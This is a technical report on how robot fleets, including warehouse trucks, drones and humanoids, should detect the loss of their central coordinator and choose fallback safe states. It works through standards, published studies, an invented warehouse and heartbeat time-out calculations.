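# How robot fleets should behave when they lose central coordination

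## What a central coordinator does and what a fleet loses without it

A robot fleet is a group of machines that share a space and a workload, such as carts that carry shelves through a warehouse, drones that fly a light show, or humanoids that move boxes between conveyor lines. In many fleets, a single computer system directs the robots. Vendors call it fleet control, fleet management or master control. This report uses "central coordinator" for all of these, meaning the system that assigns tasks, grants right of way and maintains a shared record of the fleet's state.

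Amazon had deployed hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots by 2025. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes warehouse floors where a centralized coordinator issues tasks to hundreds of robots. Each robot's movement constrains its neighbours, which can cause congestion, "traffic waves" or deadlock, in which each robot waits for another to move first. These problems can occur even when every robot is working properly, which is why a fleet needs some form of coordination.

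### The coordinator's jobs

VDA 5050 is a common interface that lets one coordinator direct robots from different makers. The German car industry association VDA publishes it with the machinery association VDMA. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) makes the coordinator responsible for assigning orders, calculating routes for robots that follow fixed lines, resolving deadlocks, scheduling charging, managing waiting positions and operating doors and lifts. The robot works out its own position, drives its route, performs its actions and reports its status. The coordinator also detects and resolves communication errors, so nobody does this when the coordinator is missing. The interface is a voluntary recommendation, and VDA warns against treating it as a safety standard.

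*An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (van Duijkeren, Palmieri and colleagues at Bosch, 2023) describes a simple, common method of task assignment, in which each job goes to the robot that can reach the job's starting point soonest. Even this method requires knowing the positions and workloads of the whole fleet. A robot on its own can finish its current job, but it can't know whether another robot has already taken the next one.

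Managing right of way is more complicated. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) models a warehouse as a grid of cells with one shared reservation table. Each route is a list of cell-time pairs. The planner routes one robot at a time and adds each finished route to the table, and later routes must avoid the pairs already there. If robot A has reserved a crossing at second 20, robot B must wait or go around. The table also records movements between cells, so that two robots cannot be routed to swap places head-on.

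Such a table stays correct only while the robots keep to schedule. If a pedestrian delays a robot by ten seconds, all of its later entries are wrong. Factory systems therefore add a layer that tracks actual progress and lets one robot at a time onto each stretch of road, as van Duijkeren and colleagues explain. A robot that loses contact may still have an old copy of the plan, but it gets none of these corrections. It also cannot plan as far ahead. In their account, the robot's own planner looks up to about ten seconds ahead, while the coordinator plans routes for tasks that start between 30 seconds and 30 minutes later. Ten seconds is enough to avoid a collision, but not to detect that the robot is about to join a queue that will block an exit.

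The shared map contains facts that no sensor can detect. Under VDA 5050, the coordinator keeps the full road network, including which robots may use which stretches. It leaves forbidden stretches out of each robot's orders and never sends the restrictions themselves. A robot that has lost contact could therefore see that an aisle is clear but have no way to learn that it is closed to robots of its width.

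Local information is still useful, though, for predicting how robots will move over the next minute. Amazon Robotics trained four models to predict robot movements 60 seconds ahead and tested them on seven days of unseen data from seven warehouse floors. The model that used only each robot's surroundings, including its 30 nearest neighbours, had an average position error of 8.68 metres. A model almost nine times larger that used information from the whole floor had an error of 16.11 metres. The comparison is rough, because the smaller model also had about seven times as many robot-hours of training data. The robots in the data were also following a working coordinator, so the result doesn't show how well they would move without one.

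Some situations need a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43. The agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from centres in the United States and 250 from those abroad. This many agents can keep up only while requests are rare and spread out, and outsiders cannot check how rare they are. None of the seven companies that answered an inquiry by US Senator Ed Markey disclosed how often remote helpers step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

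The last of the coordinator's jobs is to stop the whole fleet. VDA 5050 sends pause and cancel commands at "best effort" quality, which means that the sender transmits once and gets no confirmation of delivery, so a stop command can miss some robots even in normal operation. Collision protection runs on the robot itself. Van Duijkeren and colleagues describe a separate safety controller, fed by certified laser scanners, that overrides any motion command when something enters the protected area. Without the coordinator, a robot keeps this protection but gets no warning of dangers out of its sight, such as a fire in the next hall.

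How much of this work a robot can do alone depends on its body as well as its software.

| Coordinator's job | Warehouse robot alone | Drone alone | Humanoid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks | Finishes its current load; may duplicate another robot's work if it picks the next | Flies a stored mission; cannot safely take over another drone's part | Finishes the current handling step; same risk of duplication |
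| Granting right of way | Brakes for what it senses; cannot settle who goes first at a blind crossing | Keeps its distance only if it senses its neighbours or receives their positions | Stops or steps aside for people, and must keep its balance while doing so |
| Common map and positions | Finds itself on a stored map; loses sight of robots beyond sensor range | Usually finds itself by satellite navigation; loses the others' flight plans | Finds itself and nearby objects; loses changes made elsewhere on the site |
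| Passing hard cases to people | Waits for someone to walk up to it | Has nobody at hand, so it needs a preset rule | Can ask people nearby, if its makers provided for that |
| Stopping the fleet | Stops itself by braking | Must go on hovering or come down | Can stop walking, but a two-legged model needs power to stay upright |

### An invented warehouse

Suppose a warehouse has 200 robots with a top speed of 2 m/s and a braking rate of 1 m/s². Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, so a robot at full speed stops in 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres, which takes 2 seconds. Once per second, the coordinator sends each robot a heartbeat, a short message whose absence suggests that the link or the coordinator has failed. Five remote operators handle the hard cases. One main aisle connects storage to the packing stations, and 10 robots a minute pass through it.

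These figures are close to real ones. Van Duijkeren and colleagues put typical factory fleets at 50 to 200 robots with speeds of 0.7 to 1.5 m/s, so the invented fleet is large and a little fast. Early warehouses built by Kiva, which became Amazon Robotics, typically had about 200 robots, according to *Optimal Target Assignment and Path Finding for Teams of Agents* (2016). Five operators for 200 robots is one per 40, close to Waymo's ratio.

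We can calculate some of the consequences. A robot at full speed travels 2 metres between heartbeats. If it brakes as soon as one heartbeat fails to arrive, it stops 4 metres from where it received the last one. The whole fleet takes 20 minutes to pass through the main aisle. If all 200 robots ask for help at once and each request takes a minute, the last robot waits 40 minutes for an answer.

### Ways to lose the coordinator

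The mildest case is a single robot losing contact because its radio fails or it drives into a spot without coverage. The other 199 carry on, and the coordinator still has the missing robot's last position and order. In the forum thread *[RMF] Fault tolerance?*, achille (2020), a user of Open-RMF, open-source software that coordinates fleets of different makes, asked what happens when a robot ends its task in a Wi-Fi dead zone or when the entire network goes down for ten minutes. The reply was that dead zones are normal and that each vendor's fleet manager should handle them, for instance by supplying estimated positions. Such an estimate can be badly wrong if the robot has stopped in the meantime. The user answered that no very large site can guarantee coverage everywhere, so robots there have to keep working as best they can.

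A partition is a split of the network into groups that can talk within themselves but not with each other. For example, a failed switch might leave 80 robots in the north hall able to reach one another but not the coordinator or the other 120 robots. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) cites reports that partitions occur as often as once a week in production networks and take tens of minutes to hours to repair. In a partial partition, two groups lose contact with each other while a third can still reach both, so machines disagree about whether a server is up. Partial partitions caused 29% of the 136 system failures in the study. The same mechanism applies to robot fleets, but the percentage does not, because the study covered databases and other data-centre software and included only failures that a partition alone can trigger.

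Traffic can also fail in only one direction. Alquraan and colleagues describe a case where a main server could send messages but not receive them. Its heartbeats kept reaching the backup server, so the backup never took over and the system hung. In the invented warehouse, the same fault would mean that robots kept getting normal heartbeats from a coordinator that had stopped receiving their positions.

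When the coordinator's server fails, all 200 robots lose it in the same second, but their radios still work, so they may be able to talk to each other. In Open-RMF, according to the forum thread *Fleet Management*, all robots report their intended paths to a central schedule, but robots in conflict negotiate a solution peer to peer. The reply to achille says the core software predicts the conflict and starts the negotiation, so even this arrangement depends on a central component.

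A slow or lossy link is harder to classify because contact comes and goes. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) sets up simulations of 20 to 100 robots with loss probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%. If the invented warehouse lost heartbeats at those rates, and each loss were independent, the chance that a robot had missed its last three heartbeats would be the loss rate cubed, or 0.8%, 6.4% and 21.6%. At any moment, about 2, 13 or 43 of the 200 robots would have gone three seconds without a heartbeat while the coordinator was running normally. Real losses cluster, for instance behind a metal rack, so long silences are more common for robots there.

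Jamming means that someone deliberately floods the radio channel with noise. Its effect is much like that of a bad link, but the jammer chooses when and where it happens. A jammer can therefore trigger whatever behavior the robots are preset to follow when they lose contact.

In the remaining case, every link works but the orders are wrong, so a rule that waits for a missing heartbeat does not help. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, gives preliminary findings on a light show in Orlando, Florida, for which an operator launched 500 drones on 21 December 2024. After a reboot, all systems showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed. But the file with the final flight paths had never gone out to the fleet, and the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees. Drones collided as they moved to their first formation, and one struck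 a child in the face and chest. The pilot then judged that pausing the show would be riskier than continuing, and let the remaining drones finish.

### Why silence is ambiguous

A failed radio, a network partition, a failed server, a bad link and a jammer can all look the same to a robot, because in each case an expected message does not arrive. When computers exchange messages with no limit on delay and no synchronised clocks, one process cannot tell whether another has stopped or is running very slowly. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no protocol can guarantee agreement in that setting if even one process may stop. Robots do have clocks, so they can treat a long enough silence as a failure. If the time-out is too short, they will treat a slow coordinator as a failed one, and if it is too long, they will keep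 moving on old information.

A robot may also stay connected after the coordinator has crashed, because VDA 5050 messages pass through a broker, a relay program that can keep running without the coordinator. The broker notifies the coordinator if a robot disconnects unexpectedly. But none of the channels that the coordinator publishes to robots (orders, instant actions, zone data and responses) is a heartbeat, so a designer who wants one has to add it. Hearing other robots would help by showing a robot that its own radio works, but it would not show whether the server has died or a network partition has cut the robot off from it.

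The right response depends on what has failed. If only one robot has lost contact, it can stop, and the coordinator will route the others around it. If the coordinator's server has failed, nothing will route the others around a stopped robot, and one that stops in the main aisle will block it.

### Stopping, carrying on and spreading

Fallback behaviour is what a robot is programmed to do once it judges that it cannot reach the coordinator. It should bring the robot to a safe state, which is a condition the robot can reach and maintain for a stated time with acceptable risk to people and other machines. Designers choose between two basic approaches. A fail-stop design halts the robot on a fault, so a warehouse robot brakes and stands still until someone restarts it. A fail-operational design keeps a reduced function going. For example, a drone that has lost its link flies a stored route home.

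Correlated fallback means that many robots enter the same fallback behaviour at about the same time because they share a trigger or a rule. In the invented warehouse, for example, all 200 robots brake within one second because they all count the same missing heartbeat. Robotaxis from Waymo and from Baidu have stopped in groups on public streets, leaving people stuck behind them even though each car was standing still as designed.

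A cascading failure spreads because each failed unit makes others more likely to fail. For example, if one robot stops in the main aisle, the queue behind it can back up across a junction and block robots bound for other parts of the building. If 10 robots arrive each minute, a six-minute stop holds up 60 of them. Correlated fallback doesn't need such a chain, but it can easily start one, because when 200 robots stop at once, some will be standing in junctions.

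After the link fails, a robot can't receive new rules, map corrections or permissions. It has only what it already carries, including any stretch of route that the coordinator has released to it. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) proposes that every robot contain a policy engine that checks each action against local rules, a recovery manager that can retry, undo, replan or escalate, and an interface through which a person can intervene. Someone still has to decide, for a particular fleet and floor, what each robot must hold, know and be allowed to do before the link fails.

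## Choosing a safe state for each kind of robot

A warehouse truck that loses its coordinator can brake and stay parked for days. Without motor power, however, a drone falls and a two-legged robot collapses. The designer therefore has to choose a safe state for each type of robot and each place it works.

### Seven fallback actions

Stopping at once is the simplest choice. It requires no map or knowledge of other robots, and a truck in the invented warehouse can do it in 2 metres. If the floor is level and the brakes hold without power, the truck can stay there until someone comes, even with a flat battery. But hard braking can tip a tall load, and a truck that stops in the main aisle holds up the traffic behind it.

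A robot can instead drive to the next clear place, such as a marked bay beside the aisle. This keeps junctions open, but the robot has to move without a central coordinator to assign right of way. Driving slowly makes this much less dangerous. At 0.5 m/s, a truck with the same brakes stops in 12.5 centimetres, though it needs 30 seconds to reach a bay 15 metres away. The robot's stored map has to include the bay and a second choice in case another robot is already there.

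Finishing the current action makes sense when the half-done state is the most dangerous one. A truck with its forks halfway under a pallet is safer if it takes a few more seconds to finish, and so is a humanoid leaning over a conveyor with a box. The rule needs a time limit and a narrow definition of the action, because setting down a box takes seconds, but delivering it could mean ten minutes of driving on old orders.

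Holding position means staying in place under power, as when a drone hovers or a humanoid stands. The robot can resume quickly if the link comes back, but it uses energy while it waits. The safe holding time is the energy left after reserving enough for the final step, such as landing, divided by the power used to hold. For example, a drone that can hover for 30 minutes on a full battery has 7.5 minutes left at 25% charge. If landing takes 2.5 minutes of that, including a margin, the drone can hold for 5 minutes before it must land.

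Returning and landing are mainly choices for drones. A return flight brings the drone back to its crew, but it needs a stored route, working navigation and enough battery to fly against a headwind. A drone that lands promptly no longer needs power to fly, but the safety of the landing depends on the ground below.

A robot can also keep working in a limited way, for instance by driving slowly or taking no new jobs. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) describes a way to do this around local hazards such as a fallen object, which in practice can trigger an emergency stop of the whole fleet. Its method closes off a small "dead zone" instead, and robots whose routes miss the zone continue as normal. A robot whose route crosses it either drives in and stays there or, if it is far enough away, goes around counterclockwise. The paper proves that robots going around will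 not collide if they keep a minimum distance from each other. The proof assumes a grid floor and messages that arrive without delay, and the zones cover less than 1% of the floor. A disconnected robot would not receive the message about a new zone, so it needs another source of information about hazards, or a time limit after which it stops.

People nearby are a reason to avoid every option that involves moving, unless the robot is standing in their way out.

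### Stopping with and without power

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three categories. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has stopped and then cuts it. Category 2 stops the machine and leaves the power on. According to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, the choice depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. For a truck with a tall load, category 1 allows a gentler stop than category 0. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for stopping when there is danger and reserves it for changing operating mode.

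ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires brakes that act when the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering, according to ANSI, the US standards institute. The brakes must also be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. In the invented warehouse, that range has to be at least 2 metres at full speed, or 2.4 metres if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act. Every truck also needs an emergency stop, as Ogorelysheva and colleagues note.

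A truck that has lost only its coordinator still has power, speed control and steering. It can therefore drive on to a clear place, and the designer has to decide whether it should.

### Minimal risk condition

In automated driving, a minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. A level 4 vehicle reaches this condition by itself, while a level 3 vehicle may depend on a human driver to take over.

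Pulling over to the roadside is the standard example, but the definition sets no minimum for how safe the stopping place must be, so a stop in a live traffic lane might also qualify. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum. He argues that a car should be classified as level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not.

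A warehouse specification can have the same gap. A truck meets the requirement "the robot comes to a stop" whether it stops in a parking bay or across a junction. A usable specification also states where the robot may stop and how long it may stay there.

### Robots that fall without power

A walking humanoid falls if its power is cut, so the usual safety assumption that a machine is harmless once its power is off doesn't hold for it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens, calls the failure of this assumption the "fail-passive gap". The humanoid's safe state is a balanced standstill, which lasts only while its sensors, computer, motors and battery keep working.

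A humanoid's stop doesn't fit the stop categories well. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken it to category 1, but category 1 ends with a power cut, which would make a standing humanoid fall. While the robot is balancing under power, its stop is closer to category 2, which wenglor rules out for dangerous situations. The robot could sit down or lock itself into a dock before the power goes off, but that takes time and a suitable place.

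The gap also makes certification difficult. In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, two switches that cut the power have a calculated rate of 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one every 79,000 years. Nobody has established such a figure for the software that keeps a humanoid upright.

Ding and colleagues also tested what happens when the connection drops. Their robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid about 1.3 metres tall and weighing about 35 kg, moved small cubes in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. They broke the connection in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, and ran three trials of each. In all 12 trials the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A robot that falls in one stop out of five would still make 12 stops in a row without falling about 7% of the time.

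The stopping time depends on where the robot is in its stride. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it must finish the step first. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds from the moment someone crosses the light curtain around the cell. At 1.6 m/s, the walking speed used in the relevant standard, a person covers about 1.8 metres in that time.

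A humanoid cannot stop from some movements without falling. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to stop a G1 humanoid, along with two estimators of whether a stop is still possible. In simulation, the robot stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate was above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and dropped off at around 2 to 3 m/s. The rate would be different for warehouse work, but at 96.4%, about seven of 200 humanoids would fall if they all stopped at the same moment.

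When the estimators indicate that a stop is impossible, the robot switches its joints to a damped mode and goes down. In a separate test with 16,161 simulated stops, this check wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that would fail and rejected 1,491 that would have succeeded. It would have dropped about two robots that could have stayed upright for each one it was right to let fall, which may or may not be acceptable depending on who is nearby.

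Long and colleagues then ran 30 trials of each of five motions on a real G1. On the hardest motion, 28 stops failed, and on each of the three easiest, one to three failed. They inferred the failures from the estimators' readings because they had not recorded the robot's posture.

Even a robot that keeps its balance can hit something while stopping. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a fallback for a G1 robot that picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it and puts it down. The fallback brings the robot to a standing posture with both feet on the ground and its arms raised beside its body, regardless of its surroundings. When the fallback was simulated from 12,564 moments sampled evenly through the task, 28.7% of attempts ended in a collision or a fall. Typically, the upper body struck something while the legs stayed still.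 The risk was highest during picking and placing and low during steady walking, so a robot at a conveyor should usually withdraw its arms before moving into the standing posture.

Sun and colleagues also trained a monitor to recognise moments when stopping is unsafe. On the real robot, it caught 94.1% of them but raised a false alarm at 30% of the safe moments. In simulations, a grippier floor reduced the share of unsafe moments it caught from 88.8% to 74.7%.

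They argue that a stricter setting, which catches over 99% of unsafe moments in simulation, satisfies SIL 2, a reliability grade for safety functions. At that setting, the monitor gives false alarms at 38% of safe moments. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, write that a learned monitor does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification. Ding and colleagues have the stronger position, because SIL grades also cover hardware faults, which a score on simulated moments does not measure.

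If a fall is unavoidable, the robot can reduce the impact. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which a G1 with a trained falling strategy had 68.3% lower peak contact forces and 78.4% lower peak joint torques than in an unprotected fall. The training gave most weight to protecting the head and hands. These figures measure damage to the robot, and a fall that does little damage to the robot could still injure a person underneath it.

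### Standards for balancing robots

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which presents the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, notes that a humanoid can still topple after it brakes every joint and switches off the power. Most safety standards require that a stop not introduce new hazards, but a humanoid may have to take a step or swing its arms to stop. The group found no standard test for whether a robot's balance functions work.

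The study group also sketches a possible rule, as an illustration rather than a recommendation, based on a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height. When someone enters the zone, the robot stands still with both feet down, in a pose from which it would fall away from that person. The average humanoid in the group's data is 163 cm tall, which gives a zone of 8.3 square metres. It weighs 66 kg, almost twice as much as the G1 in the stopping tests, so the results of those tests may not hold for it.

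ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, according to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1. The new standard covers industrial mobile robots, on legs or wheels, that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft under consultation. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would mean publication around mid-2028.

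The standard applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It does not cover robots that a person steers remotely, or the hazards of loads such as acids or molten metal. Part 2 will cover integrating the robots into a particular application. ISO's public summary gives no limits for stopping times or falls, so a designer cannot yet take a target from it.

Other standards help only partly. A revision of ISO 13482 for robots in homes and commercial settings is in its approval phase, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. In the United States, Part 1 of the R15.08 series on industrial mobile robots is the only safety standard Prather and Keller found that does not exclude legged robots, but its stability rules cover only payloads that are too heavy or too far from the base. ANSI lists a 2026 reaffirmation of Part 1 and a new Part 3 on the duties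 of companies that use the robots.

### Two humanoids carrying one crate

Suppose two humanoids carry a 20 kg crate at 0.5 m/s, one walking behind the other. Both lose the coordinator and start to stop at the same moment. The front robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop and the rear robot takes 1.3, the shortest and longest stopping times in the Siemens trials. If both slow down evenly, the front robot travels 12.5 centimetres and the rear robot 32.5. The crate is rigid, so the rear robot pushes it 20 centimetres towards the front robot. Their arms may absorb some of this, but either robot could lose its balance, even if the same stop works when it is alone. The trials used a single robot and a one-inch cube, so their clean record is weak evidence about this case.

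It is worse if only one robot loses contact and stops, because the other keeps walking and the mismatch grows by half a metre every second.

Standing still with the crate in their hands is also a poor safe state, because the motors have to hold up the weight and the battery drains. It is better for the crate to be on the floor with both robots standing clear of it. The first robot to lose contact alerts its partner over a direct radio link. Both slow down over the same two seconds, lower the crate 1 metre at 0.2 m/s, which takes five seconds, and let go. If the direct link has failed too, a steady push or pull at the hands can be the signal to stop. Both robots need this procedure before they pick up the crate.

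### Safe alone, unsafe together

Trucks that never touch each other can create a similar problem. Suppose an open strip 10 metres wide leads to a fire exit in the invented warehouse, and each parked truck blocks 1 metre of it. The trucks' fallback rule is to stop at the next clear place, which is often the strip, because staff keep it free for emergencies. Ten trucks parked there side by side would block the exit completely, but a test of one truck would find nothing wrong, because 9 metres would still be open.

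A rule that every truck must leave a 1.2-metre gap would help if the trucks arrived one at a time, because the ninth truck would find only 2 metres free and drive on. But if several trucks pull in together, each can measure the gap before the others have stopped.

It is safer to decide in advance where trucks may park. Each truck stores the strip as a no-parking area and has its own bay elsewhere. A truck that loses contact in the middle of the strip then drives 5 metres to get clear, which takes 10 seconds at 0.5 m/s. If a person or another truck is in its path, it still has to stop, so staff need a way to release its brakes and push it aside.

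Smith points out that when Waymo's robotaxis stopped during a power outage in San Francisco, some were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. He suggests this may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

Humanoids need even more room, because they can still fall after they stop. Ten of average height would need at least 83 square metres of floor to stop in separate zones of the kind Prather and Keller sketch. If they stood closer together, one that fell could knock over the next.

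### Choices by robot and place

The choices below are starting points for a risk assessment. They assume that each robot's own sensors, navigation and brakes still work, and that ground robots stop for anyone in their path.

| Robot | Where it loses contact | What it does first | If the silence continues | How long this stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse truck | Storage aisle | Slows down and drives to its assigned bay | Stands with its brakes on | Days, on a level floor |
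| Warehouse truck | Junction in the main aisle | Clears the junction at low speed, then stops | Moves to its bay if the way is clear | Until the queue behind it reaches another junction |
| Warehouse truck | Strip in front of a fire exit | Drives out of the strip | Stands in its bay; if stuck in the strip, staff push it out | No safe waiting time inside the strip |
| Delivery drone | Above an empty field | Holds position briefly | Returns, or lands if the battery is too low | Minutes in the air; much longer on the ground |
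| Delivery drone | Above a busy street | Leaves by a stored route | Lands at a prepared site | Until it reaches its landing reserve |
| Delivery drone | Above a customer's garden, lowering a parcel | Finishes if its camera shows clear ground; otherwise pulls the parcel up | Returns | Seconds with the parcel on the line |
| Humanoid | Open floor | Completes its step and stands with both feet down | Sits down or docks | Until the battery reaches the reserve for sitting down |
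| Humanoid | Conveyor, with its arms over the belt | Sets down or withdraws the box, then steps back | Stands clear of the belt, then sits down | Seconds over a moving belt |
| Humanoid | Stairs | Walks to the nearest landing | Sits down there, leaving room to pass | Seconds on the steps; longer on the landing |

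## Deciding that the coordinator is gone

Before taking any fallback action, a robot has to judge that the coordinator is out of reach. The usual method is a heartbeat time-out, in which the receiver measures the time since the last heartbeat and raises an alarm when that time reaches a set limit. The coordinator needs such a timer for each robot, and each robot needs one for the coordinator.

### The coordinator's timer

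The broker that relays VDA 5050 messages uses the MQTT protocol. The MQTT standard, published by OASIS, defines a keep-alive time for each connection. The robot must send something at least that often. If it has nothing else to send, it sends a ping, which the broker answers. If the broker receives nothing for one and a half times the keep-alive time, it closes the connection.

The broker then alerts the coordinator by publishing a "last will", a message the robot gave the broker when it connected. The robot wrote this message in advance, so it doesn't include the robot's last position, and VDA notes that its timestamp is always out of date.

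The keep-alive time is typically a few minutes, according to OASIS. If it is set to two minutes, the broker could take three minutes to notice that a robot is missing, and a robot moving at 2 m/s could drive 360 metres in that time. The invented warehouse would need a keep-alive time of 2 seconds to notice within 3 seconds. MQTT version 5 can delay the last will and drop it if the robot reconnects in time, which avoids alarms over brief dropouts. VDA 5050 also accepts version 3.1.1, which lacks this feature.

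VDA warns against using the connection message to check a robot's health. The coordinator has status reports for that, but a robot has to send one only when something relevant changes or 30 seconds have passed since the last report. A healthy parked robot can therefore be silent for half a minute.

### The robot's timer

The last will informs the coordinator but not the robot. A robot can ping the broker, but an answer shows only that the broker is working. The standard gives the wait for that answer only as "a reasonable amount of time". An older version specified one keep-alive interval. Someone proposed in the OASIS issue tracker that the standard recommend no figure.

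The robot therefore needs its own timer, which resets each time a heartbeat arrives from the coordinator. The planner, which grants right of way, should send the heartbeats, because a separate program could keep sending them after the planner has frozen. A counter in each heartbeat lets the robot recognise one that arrives late. If the heartbeat also includes the number of the last report the coordinator received from that robot, the robot can detect a link that has failed in only one direction.

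Drones in NASA's 2019 city trials used a two-way exchange of this kind. In *Automated Management of Small Unmanned Aircraft System Communications and Navigation Contingency*, Jung and Nag describe how ground stations continuously sent heartbeats and the drone acknowledged them. When an interruption reached the limit chosen by the operator, for example five seconds, the drone returned to its launch point.

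### Three misses or five

Each of the 200 robots in the invented warehouse should receive one heartbeat per second, or 17.28 million a day across the fleet. Suppose 1% fail to arrive, and each loss is independent of the others. The chance that three particular heartbeats in a row all go missing is 0.01³, or one in a million, so a limit of three misses gives about 17 false alarms a day across the fleet. A limit of five gives one in about 580 days, but robots travel farther before they react. At full speed, a robot drives 6 metres before it reaches the three-miss limit and 10 metres before it reaches the five-miss limit, plus 2 metres to brake.

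The advantage of five is less clear in practice than in these numbers, because real radio losses come in clusters. Suppose that 1% of heartbeats still go missing overall, but that after any loss the next heartbeat has a 50% chance of going missing too. Each extra miss in the limit then only halves the number of false alarms, instead of dividing it by 100.

| Misses before the alarm | Distance driven at 2 m/s | False alarms a day, independent losses | False alarms a day, clustered losses |
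|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 m | About 1,700 | 43,200 |
| 3 | 6 m | About 17 | 21,600 |
| 5 | 10 m | One in about 580 days | 5,400 |
| 13 | 26 m | Practically none | About 21 |

When losses are clustered, a limit of 13 misses gives roughly the false-alarm rate expected from a limit of three without clustering. The designer therefore can't set a time-out from the average loss rate alone, and has to record how long the gaps last on the actual floor with the racks full.

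Measurements on real networks show the same pattern. *Which $\Diamond \mathcal{P}$ Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) compared 13 failure detectors, programs that judge from messages whether another computer has crashed, using heartbeats recorded between four computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium for 24 hours per setting. With ten heartbeats a second, allowing 2 seconds for detection instead of half a second cut the lowest achievable false-alarm rate by a factor of about 28. That change raises the limit from roughly 5 missed heartbeats to 20. If each heartbeat had an independent 1% chance of being lost, it would have cut false alarms by a factor of 10³⁰.

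More frequent heartbeats helped only when detection had to be very fast. When the detectors had 100 milliseconds to detect a failure, going from 10 to 100 heartbeats a second removed 99% of false alarms, largely because heartbeats at the slower rate are 100 milliseconds apart. With 500 milliseconds, the slower rate did slightly better. A warehouse that can wait several seconds would probably gain little from a faster heartbeat.

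No detector was best in every setting. When at least half a second was allowed for detection, the detector that performed best most often used both a short and a long history of arrival times, so it could react to sudden delays while still accounting for normal timing. Another design sends a query and repeats it before suspecting a crash. This design had over 80% fewer false alarms than the next best in live tests with 100 messages a second and a 500-millisecond limit.

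One recording contained a gap of 219.7 seconds between heartbeats due every 10 milliseconds, although the sender had not crashed. In the same recording, 99.9% of gaps were under 68 milliseconds. The heartbeats travelled over internet links, so these figures don't apply to warehouse radio, but no usable time-out would be long enough to cover such a gap. The gap counted as only one false alarm, but the detector wrongly reported a crash for almost four minutes. Fleet operators should therefore track both the number of false alarms and how long they last.

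### Slow or dead

If a network puts no limit on delay, any time-out can be wrong. Suppose a robot waits 5 seconds after each heartbeat before deciding that the coordinator is gone. In one case, the coordinator crashes just after sending a heartbeat. In another, it is healthy but the next heartbeat takes 6 seconds to arrive. The robot receives the same messages during the 5 seconds in both cases, so it has to make the same decision, which will be wrong in one of them. A longer time-out doesn't solve this, because the delay in the second case can be longer still.

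The impossibility proof by Fischer and colleagues starts from this ambiguity. They wrote that the proof shows the need for realistic assumptions about timing, and does not rule out solutions in practice. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, instead studied detectors that may make mistakes. They described these detectors by their completeness (whether they suspect crashed computers) and accuracy (whether they avoid suspecting working ones). They proved that a group can reach agreement even with some detectors that never stop making mistakes.

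The detectors in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues follow a standard called "eventually perfect". Such a detector eventually suspects every crashed computer permanently and, after some point, stops suspecting working ones. One way to approach this is to lengthen the time-out after each false alarm, as *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes. If delays have some upper limit, the time-out eventually exceeds it.

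A moving robot must detect the loss of its coordinator within a fixed time, so its time-out needs an upper limit. For example, suppose a robot may travel at most 12 metres between the last heartbeat and standstill. If it needs 2 metres to brake, it can travel the other 10 at its full speed of 2 metres per second, which takes 5 seconds. A time-out that adapts to the network must not exceed those 5 seconds unless the robot slows down.

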